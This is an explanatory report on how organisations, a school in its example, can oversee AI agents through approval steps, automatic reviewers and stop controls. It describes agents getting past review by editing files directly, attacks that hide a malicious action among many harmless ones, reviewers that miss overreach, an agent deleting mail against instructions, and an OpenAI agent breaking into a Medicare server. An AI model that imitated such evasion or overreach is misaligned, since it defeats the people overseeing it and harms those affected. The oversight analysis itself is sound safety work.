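| f | The chance that the reviewer refuses a good action |
| B | The value of that good action |

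The left side is the average loss that the review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the average value lost when the reviewer refuses a useful action.

The illustrative figures below are for a case where one action in 200 is harmful (p = 0.005), review costs $30 an hour, and the officer never refuses a good action (f = 0).

| | Routine absence note | Message to all 900 families |
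|---|---|---|
| Loss if harmful | $150 | $20,000 |
| Cost of review | $0.50 (one minute) | $2.50 (five minutes) |
| Average loss prevented if h = 0.5 | $0.375 | $50 |
| Average loss prevented if h = 0.136 | $0.102 | $13.60 |
| Ask for approval? | No | Yes |

The lower catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. At that rate, reviewing the absence note is even less worthwhile, but the message to 900 families is still worth five minutes of review. People did much better in a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, catching about two thirds of the threats. At that rate, reviewing the absence note would just break even. However, people playing a game about threats are presumably looking for them.

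Refusing harmless actions can also be costly. Participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused about 8% of harmless requests when they saw only a short description. If a useful absence note is worth $5, refusing 8% of them would add an average of about $0.40 to the cost of each review.

An average loss of $150 can also include a rare but very large loss. Suppose one in every 100 harmful notes tells a barred parent like Mark Reed that his child is not in school, causing a loss of $50,000. If the officer would catch half of these notes, reviewing every note would prevent another $1.25 of loss per note on average, and the answer would change to "ask". But if the court order exists only on paper, the officer would catch almost none of them, so asking would prevent almost none of that loss.

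The rule also treats a small chance of a terrible outcome as equal to a larger chance of a mild one. A school may reasonably refuse to treat them as equal when a child's safety is at stake. It should therefore require approval for decisions about people, and keep control of the agent's permissions itself, without first calculating whether this is worthwhile.

### Why more checkpoints can stop less harm

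The rule applies to each action separately, but the officer has to divide limited attention among all of them. Catch rates seem to fall as requests accumulate, so each extra checkpoint can lower *h* for the others.

Suppose the officer reviews one message to all 900 families and has a 50% chance of catching it if it is harmful. On average, this review prevents $50 of loss. The school then adds the day's 21 routine messages to the queue. If the officer's catch rate stays at 50%, the 22 reviews prevent about $58 of loss. If it falls below about 43%, they prevent less loss than reviewing the first message alone did. Either way, the school pays for another 21 minutes of work.

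*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this effect. The simulated reviewer catches everything up to a set number of reviews. Each additional review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
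|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the fatigue curve is not based on measurements of real people. The best shares in the table would also be far too high for most offices, because about two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, compared with one in 200 in the school example.

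An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions in the simulation, the malicious action got through 40% of the time when the software referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when the software referred 26%.

Adding a few well-chosen checkpoints may take very little extra attention from reviewers. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval policies to records of 2,158 agent runs. A policy based mainly on whether an action reads or writes data would have paused 18 of the 29 harmful actions they could trace to attacks. Their own policy, which also covered ways data could leave after the agent had read it, such as web requests, would have paused all 29. It would have raised the number of approval requests in harmless runs from 1,895 to 1,904. No person reviewed these requests, so the comparison shows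 which actions each policy would pause, but not whether reviewers would make the right decisions.

Agents can also interrupt people with questions of their own. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies "interruption budgets", which limit how often an agent can ask discretionary questions. A school could use such a limit to stop its agent from asking about the wording of every letter. Mandatory approvals should not count towards the limit, because an agent that has run out of questions must still wait for approval before messaging 900 families.

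### Act, notify or approve

Several organisations have published schemes that sort actions into tiers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that treating every action alike either slows routine work or lets serious decisions through unchecked. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Authorization you build*, include examples from education. IMDA describes the tiers that Dayos, a business software company, uses for an agent that handles internal IT requests.

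| Scheme | Agent acts | Agent acts and a person is told | A person approves first | Stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Low-risk, reversible actions | Medium-risk actions | High-risk or irreversible actions | None |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Actions that change nothing | Changes that the agent's user can fully restore | Changes that are costly or hard to put right | Irreversible actions: never autonomous |
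| UT Austin | Reading and private, reversible edits | Shared drafts | Emails and grades | Deleting data: two people or an emergency procedure |
| Dayos | Password resets and access requests | None | Corrections to links between systems | Security and permission changes: staff only |

All three general schemes would probably make every absence note wait for approval, because nobody can unsend an email. The cost calculation favoured sending routine notes without approval. The schemes are a sensible starting point for a new agent, but they put a two-line absence note in the same tier as a message to every family. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility is no substitute for judging how serious an action is. In their draft catalogue of agent tools, 115 of the 203 tools that can change something count as irreversible, so a school that relied on reversibility alone could soon have a long queue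 of actions waiting for approval.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, note that very fine categories are a burden to maintain, though coarse ones delay safe actions. People can also disagree about how to rate a tool. In *Can You Undo It?*, one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the catalogue's ratings with help from an AI system and agreed with only 75. The reviewer gave 67 of the other 73 tools a stricter rating.

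Dayos's scheme shows how hard it is to draw these boundaries. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible and lets the agent handle them, but reserves permission changes for staff. It may mean only minor kinds of access, but even then, withdrawing someone's access to a file doesn't undo what they have already learned from it.

The organisation should assign the tiers itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises designers or operators to decide when an action needs approval, and not to delegate this decision to the agent. The deletion described in *AgentAbstain* is a good reason to follow that advice.

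Holding only irreversible actions can prevent a lot of damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of making mistakes, and the agents often undid correct work. When the researchers had the software hold destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again, these reversals fell by about 72%. A written instruction to find evidence first worked almost as well, so much of the benefit may have come from requiring evidence.

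The "notify" tier depends on someone receiving an accurate notice. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one record. When the action was reversible, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs. The school's software should therefore generate notices from its log of completed actions and show the family's own words beside each absence reason.

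### Alternatives to asking

An agent can prepare a message without having permission to send it. For example, if a school's agent saves a letter as a draft, the letter goes out only when a member of staff sends it. This works well for replies to upset families, which staff will probably want to rewrite anyway, but less well for 18 urgent absence notes, which a busy officer might send unread or forget to send.

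A cap limits how much damage an agent can do before someone notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a malicious supplier page and places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review. A limit of five orders between reviews would have prevented seven eighths of the loss. IMDA describes a payroll agent whose total bank transfer cannot exceed an amount the human resources director sets before each run. In the school, a cap on messages would not stop a single message to Mark Reed. It should count recipients as well as tool calls, since one call could email all 900 families.

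Batching reduces the cost of reviewing each note. If the officer can review all 18 absence notes in three minutes, the review costs $1.50, or about eight cents a note. With the earlier figures, it would pay for itself if the officer caught more than about 11% of the harmful notes. The officer might catch fewer errors at ten seconds a note than at a minute, so the school would need to test this by planting errors.

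The officer can also choose a quiet moment to review a batch. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's performance depended on when they were interrupted. The officer could check record changes at the end of the morning, but the absence notes need attention straight away in case a child is missing.

The school can also remove a capability altogether. An attendance agent has no obvious need to message 900 families, even with approval. If the software limits it to families of pupils who are absent that day, the officer doesn't have to catch a mistaken message to the other families. Staff can still write to the whole school themselves.

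### When nobody knows the risk

The rule needs values for *p* and *L*, which a school with a new agent doesn't have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a similar model that weighs the burden of review against harm that spreads through unchecked actions, but it acknowledges that nobody has estimated the model's parameters. A calculation based on guessed values could therefore look more reliable than it is.

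Sometimes the answer is the same across a wide range of guesses about how often an action is harmful. If reviewers catch half of the harmful messages, the message to all 900 families would justify a review even if only one such message in 2,000 were harmful. For the absence note, a small difference in that rate changes the answer. Review would be worthwhile if one note in 150 were harmful but not if one in 200 were, and nobody could tell those rates apart in the agent's first week.

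A new agent should start under strict control and gain freedom as evidence accumulates. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends expanding an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and reducing them after failures. IMDA advises organisations to block any new kind of action until they have an approval policy for it.

If the officer checks 600 absence notes, would notice every error and finds none, the school can be about 95% confident that fewer than one note in 200 is harmful. At 18 notes a day, this takes about seven school weeks. An officer who catches only 13.6% of errors would have to check about 4,400 notes without finding one to give the same confidence, which would take more than a school year. The school therefore learns little about the agent from the strict period unless someone checks carefully, for example by comparing a random sample of notes with the original records.

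These figures hold only if errors occur independently and the agent stays the same, so the school should start counting again if the supplier changes the model. A run without errors is also weak evidence about *L*, because the worst kind of error may not occur in 600 notes. The safeguarding lead can probably better estimate how much harm a message to the wrong parent could do.

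## Can standing rules or automatic review replace approval of each step?

The officer could also avoid most approval requests by using standing rules or an automatic reviewer. A standing rule sets in advance whether a kind of action is always allowed, always refused or always referred to a person. An automatic reviewer, such as Claude Code's, allows, blocks or refers each action as the agent proposes it. Yan compared both with approval of every action. The participants resembled a school's office staff more closely than the programmers in most studies do.

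### Three ways to supervise the same day

In August 2026, Yan had 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through the same simulated day. The agent sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The user's task required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

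One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant. The remaining participants began by setting four standing rules. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review with referral | Own standing rules |
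|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People's own rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people who relied on their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from full approval remained statistically reliable.

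The automatic reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to participants, along with three actions that the task required. In the group that used this reviewer, overreach actions went ahead only when a participant approved them. If the software had refused all ten actions, it would have stopped the overreach but left the user without a ride to the airport.

This result also gives no sign that people read requests more carefully when they see only the doubtful ones. Participants with automatic review saw ten requests instead of 18 and approved a slightly larger share of the overreach, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

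### Why "ask me first" settled so little

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16, and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask me first" for all four kinds of action, so they would still have to decide on each action as it came up.

The rules therefore sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133. "Never" rules blocked 31 of the rest, and the other 15 ran automatically. Before the simulation, Yan had asked participants about similar actions. Some later changed their minds, approving 24 of the 56 requests for something they had said the agent should never do.

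The approval rate may be high partly because people who objected strongly to an agent reading their messages could choose "never", and then saw no requests about it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group that set rules let more overreach through even when the automatic refusals are counted in its favour. Participants may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, but they weren't asked why they approved requests.

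People understandably avoided firm rules, since three of the four categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. "Never spend money", for example, would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. In the fourth category, opening private information, both actions were overreach. "Never" would have stopped them without blocking anything people wanted, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask me first".

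Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would send back to them, and proposing narrower rules once a pattern appears. For example, after the officer has approved many absence notices to the same cleared contact, the software could offer a rule for that contact alone.

The study has several limits. It lasted about 11 minutes and had no real consequences. Yan registered the main analyses in advance, but the analysis of how the rules worked was exploratory. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the original random assignment. Excluding them gives a similar result but leaves only 16 people in that group.

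Overreach is also not always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Most people in every group approved it, and a traveller might welcome it. Excluding that call, people asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the remaining overreach.

All these rates are far above the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. Yan's participants met unwanted actions far more often, read plain descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", and only had to decide. Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command while trying to finish coding work. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so a school can't tell how much plain wording alone would help.

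Participants in all three groups reported high control over the agent. An officer who feels in control may therefore be no better protected from the agent's errors than one who doesn't. The school would learn more by planting errors to see whether officers catch them than by asking officers how much control they feel they have.

### Matching a rule to the right tools

A rule such as "never send anything outside" works only if the software can identify which tools send things. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool from its name, description and required inputs. The program applies the strictest matching rule, and prompts the user if no rule matches or the model reports low confidence. For the 113 participants, Yan assigned the categories by hand instead of relying on this program.

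On 100 unfamiliar tools, the model's main label agreed with human judgement 90% of the time, and its full set of labels matched 69%. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action on the full set of 120 tools. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools each rule should have covered, and stopped 4% that it should have left alone. Referring low-confidence cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The model had given most of the missed tools wrong labels with high confidence.

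The model also gave different action labels to five of ten deliberately difficult tools when it labelled them repeatedly. The program labels tools and ignores the details of each call, so it treats a message to one parent the same as a message to 900 families.

The school's calendar tool emails invitations, but its description might say only "add a guest to an event", so a label based on that description could easily be wrong. The attendance agent uses few tools, so a person who knows what each one does could label them by hand and test the labels.

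### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer decides

Claude Code's reviewer judges individual calls, so it can take account of the details that a label leaves out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, and its current documentation describe the following sequence:

1. The fixed rules that refuse, refer or allow actions run before the reviewer, but the software suspends any permission rule so broad that it would allow almost any program to run.
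2. The software allows actions that only read files, and edits to files inside the project folder, without calling the reviewer.
3. For most other actions, the software gives the reviewer the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own explanations and the results that tools returned.
4. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it judges the same material again, this time reasoning through the case before it answers.
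5. Hard refusals apply whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending private code or secrets outside. Other refusals give way to a listed exception or to a user's explicit request for that exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a project's history, but a direct request to do so does.
6. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run.

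A separate check scans incoming text for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent receives it.

Other companies use automatic review differently. Microsoft's code editor sends the user any call that the reviewing model does not approve, according to the company's *Manage approvals and permissions*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and the reviewer judges only requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

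If the reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and hostile text in the results can't reach it. But in the school, tool results contain most of the facts that matter. The reviewer would see the officer's instruction and the email to Mark Reed, a father, but not the attendance system's record that a court has barred him from receiving information. It also wouldn't see a mother's message saying she didn't know whether her daughter was coming in, so it couldn't tell that the agent's entry was false.

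### What the companies' own tests found

In March, Anthropic reported that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its own staff's agents. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%. The second look removed most of these false alarms, but it also raised the share of real overreach that the reviewer missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

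In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, has not agreed to everything an agent might do to clean it up, and neither has an officer who writes "sort out today's absences" agreed to every way of doing that.

Anthropic later compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a working database.

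The difference is in the same direction as in the controlled experiment, but users chose which mode to work in and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems under automatic review, the percentage for that mode would fall without any gain in safety.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting staged attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic reported these figures.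 They describe deliberate attacks, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists harder problems that remained, including what it means for a user to authorise an action and how much information a reviewer should receive. More context helps the reviewer judge an action but gives an attacker more places to hide instructions.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against its newest models with automatic review. Without the review, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models on average. The test is therefore good evidence about the models but provides little evidence about what the reviewer adds.

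OpenAI reports that in a typical batch of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer refused seven of the other 720. The agent found a safer method after four of those refusals and asked the user after the other three. In artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers also misled the reviewer, and that it does not guarantee security.

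### Outside tests with ambiguous instructions

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The instructions make the user's aim clear but deliberately leave the limits of the task unclear.

Claude Code's reviewer missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. The miss rate rises to 81.0% when actions that never reached the reviewer are included. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the software allows without review. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file directly. In an office, an agent could bypass review in the same way through any tool that is exempt from it.

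Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. A reviewer can be good at recognising plainly dangerous commands and still be poor at guessing which files a user meant.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to find out why reviewers fail. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93%, and the reviewer in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, approved 80%. The reviewers didn't block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so these tasks gave no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart.

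Stronger models did not stop the automatic reviewers from missing out-of-scope actions. The Codex reviewer missed 82 of 84, up from 77, and the Qwen Code reviewer missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second check and the software treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

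The problem was mostly missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the earlier tool results contained the rule that the action broke. In one task, a user asked the agent to remove old files without saying whose files it could delete, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's.

The researchers then added a statement of limits to each request, such as permission to delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one named project. Claude Code's reviewer judged its agent's 24 out-of-scope actions again and missed two, down from 16. Across the three products, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrong blocks also fell. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

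The results for Claude Code show how much the type of test matters:

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic: real overreach by staff's agents | 17% | 0.4%, in a separate sample |
| Apollo Research: staged attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
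| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues: ambiguous tasks, retested | 67% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues: same actions, limits stated | 8% | 2% |

Suppose the school's agent sends 3,990 messages a year and 20 are harmful, as in the earlier example. A 7% miss rate would let one or two harmful messages through, and a 70% miss rate would let through 14. Blocking 0.4% of the harmless messages would stop about 16 a year, while blocking 32% would stop about 1,270, or almost seven every school day. The school can't know in advance which end of these ranges its own agent would be near.

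Clear limits should move it towards the better end. The officer could write, "Send messages only about pupils marked absent today, only to contacts the office has cleared, and only to ask for a reason." But Yang and colleagues took their statements from the tasks' answer keys, so the statements were complete. An office's rules will have gaps, and Yan's participants mostly avoided making firm rules.

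Clear limits also don't help if the reviewer can't tell whether an action breaks them. Some commands in the tests identified a job only by a number, while earlier tool results showed who owned it. In one version of the test, the reviewer received the limits without these tool results and missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations. Adding the results reduced this to 4%. Similarly, a reviewer that receives only an email address can't know whether the office has cleared its owner.

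A reviewer can also recognise that an agent is exceeding its authority and still allow the action. In one run where the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A school that never wants its agent to answer complaints should therefore block those replies with a fixed rule, so that the reviewer can't approve one that looks harmless.

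### From code to messages

In late October 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise plans mostly still start in manual mode. The data Anthropic published with the announcement cover only Claude Code.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a setting for each tool in a connected account. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how the settings combine with automatic review:

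| Setting for the tool | In manual mode | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the tool is marked as destructive |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the check flags the action |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused |

The label "Needs approval" is easy to misread, because when automatic review is on, a tool with this setting can send an email without anyone approving it. "Always allow" is looser, because most tools with that setting skip the automatic check too.

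For a tool that sends email, the school could choose "Always ask", which Anthropic is introducing gradually. The setting covers only that tool, and the officer's answer replaces the automatic check, so a careless approval gets no second review. Scheduled tasks may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. The attendance agent starts on a schedule at 9:15, so if the officer is busy, the run could end before 18 families have heard from the school.

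Some limits apply in every mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that its browser agent is not supposed to take even with permission, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting messages. The supplier sets these standing rules, so users don't have to decide. If a school needs one of these actions, staff have to do it themselves.

Anthropic advises users to "stay close and review" when work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Most of the attendance agent's risk comes from sending messages in the school's name. For Claude Code, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

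*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes two Anthropic customers who use automatic review but make exceptions for messages to other people. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health said he had stopped automatic review from approving emails and Slack messages to others. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses automatic review for all his own code but checks the agent's code reviews of colleagues' work before it sends them. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their exceptions are stronger evidence that people who are happy to let an agent change code unattended still want to read what it writes to colleagues.

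### How far to rely on an automatic reviewer

The best reason to use an automatic reviewer is that it doesn't tire, so it can check the day's last message as carefully as the first. It is also faster than any officer and easier to test. A school can run hundreds of planted errors through it in an afternoon and repeat the test after every update, while an officer would start to expect planted errors after only a few.

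Anthropic says its automatic reviewer is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Few people stay that careful for long, so many offices would probably benefit from a reviewer that catches most obvious errors.

However, an automatic reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent. The two can run on the same model, as in Qwen Code, and even different models can make the same mistake when both lack a crucial fact. If the court order is only on paper, the agent will propose the email to Mark Reed and the reviewer will allow it, while an officer who remembers the family might stop it. A second automatic reviewer would add little unless it had access to different information.

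Automatic review also changes how much an agent does. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under manual approval. Even if each action is less likely to cause harm, total harm can rise if the agent takes many more actions. A fault in an automatic reviewer also reaches every organisation that uses it, while a careless officer at one school affects only that school.

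Finally, an automatic reviewer can't be held responsible for a decision. If the school tells Mark Reed where his son is not, the family will want to know why. Most actions pass Claude Code's reviewer at the quick yes-or-no stage, which produces no reasons, so there may be no explanation to give them. Even a recorded reason would not change who is responsible. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." The school chose the reviewer, wrote its limits and decided which messages could go out unread, and a person there has to be able to defend those choices.

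## How can a person stop an agent or undo what it did?

Some harmful actions will get past every rule and reviewer. The school then has to stop the agent, find out what it has already done, and repair the damage where possible.

### A researcher's deleted mail

In February 2026, Summer Yue let OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat, work on her email. Yue is a director of alignment and safety research at Meta (Fortune, 2026), so she had already thought about the risks. The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks (The Daily Star, *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*). Yue then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to".

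Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. The instruction to wait was lost in the process, and the agent began moving old mail to the trash in bulk. Over three minutes, Yue sent one message asking what it was doing and three telling it to stop. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was using to stop it.

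As Yan notes, her instruction was not an enforced limit. A rule in the surrounding software that held every deletion for approval would have survived compaction. Read-only access would also have worked, and it was all the agent needed to make suggestions. A trial on a full-sized copy of the inbox might have exposed the problem before any real mail was at risk. Zhong and colleagues found lost instructions in 28 of their 290 reports of file damage.

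Yue may have been able to recover much of her mail, since Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. An agent with permission to empty the trash could permanently delete them sooner.

### Why a typed "stop" can fail

The software around the model ends the run itself if it recognises a message as a stop command. Otherwise it passes the message to the model as ordinary text, and the model may or may not act on it.

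When Yue sent her messages, OpenClaw recognised "/stop" and six single words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt) as commands to stop, and only if the message contained nothing else. Judging by the code, none of her messages would have counted. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added longer phrases soon afterwards, and the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list a few more.

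| Whole message | Before the change | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | Ends the run | Ends the run |
| "stop!" | Ordinary text | Ends the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" (Yue) | Ordinary text | Ends the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" (Yue) | Ordinary text | Ends the run |
| "Do not do that" (Yue) | Ordinary text | Ends the run |
| "Please stop deleting my email" | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |

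The longer list of stop phrases helps, but people in a hurry may use words that aren't on it. The list also changes. "Wait" used to work, but OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* no longer includes it.

By default, OpenClaw now passes any other message to the model at its next turn, so a command that is already running continues until then. One command in Yue's screenshot included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. A command like that could delete a lot of mail before the model received any objection. Users can change a setting so that each new message interrupts the run. This is safer for an agent that can delete or send things, although a harmless question would also interrupt its work.

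A recognised command can also fail. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end programs it has started in the background, which is little help when the agent is ignoring its user. OpenClaw also ignores commands from people who are not on its list of permitted senders, according to the how-to site allthings.how. In the school, a deputy who saw the wrong messages going out might type "stop" to no effect, because only the attendance officer was on the list. The school therefore needs a stop control outside the conversation and at least two people who can use it from anywhere.

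### What a working stop includes

The officer first has to end the process (the running program), and closing a chat window may not do this. In OpenClaw, the chat command ends the current session but not the Gateway, the background program that receives messages and starts new runs, so the agent can begin again.

The next task is to withdraw the agent's access to each connected account. An agent usually holds a token, a digital key that lets it use an account without the password. The officer cancels the agent's tokens in the settings of the mail service, the attendance system and the calendar. Tokens may stay valid even if the officer deletes the agent's app or changes the password. Some services keep accepting a token for up to an hour after it is cancelled, which is one reason to end the agent's process as well. If the agent works through a browser, the officer has to sign it out of every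 site.

Stopping an agent is much easier if it has its own accounts. If it shares the officer's login, cutting off the agent may lock out the officer just when they need to see what happened. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a design for software that carries out agents' actions, also recommends giving the model only a dummy key instead of the real one. The model then can't copy the real key into a message or file, where it might stay usable after the agent stops.

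Queued and scheduled actions can still happen after both steps. Suppose the officer ends the run at 9:27, when six of the 18 absence messages have gone out and 12 are waiting in the mail service's queue. Those 12 no longer depend on the agent, so they will go out unless someone deletes them. The daily schedule will also try to start a new run at 9:15 the next morning.

Finally, the agent may have handed part of its task to other agents, which have their own processes and permissions. OpenClaw's stop command also ends the sub-agents that a run has started and reports how many it stopped, which is the kind of confirmation a supervisor needs. But if the school's agent has asked another organisation's agent to arrange a welfare visit, the school can't end that process and has to telephone the organisation.

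The officer should then watch the sent folder and the attendance system's change history for a few minutes. A new entry means something is still running.

Stopping an agent also leaves work half done. In the example, 12 families have not heard that their child is absent, and the officer has to call them. A stop screen that lists these families would make the calls quicker. It might also make the officer less reluctant to stop the agent, since they may reasonably fear losing track of a missing child.

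### When nobody knows there is anything to stop

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of public models, and was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare server. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

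Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email in a daily check about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

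OpenAI found its agents' breach of Australian government websites only by reviewing old runs. It began that review after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI already had records of the earlier breach, but nobody read them in time to intervene, and without the July incident the breach might have gone unnoticed for longer.

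In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. It had delayed telling the government because it wanted to give a full account, but it accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and it believes its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently.

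An attendance agent is far less capable of breaking into a server, but a school can have the same two delays. To shorten the first, the software should alert a person to unusual activity, such as a run at night, 40 messages in an hour, or any action after someone has stopped the agent. The school can test this by staging such an event and timing how long someone takes to respond.

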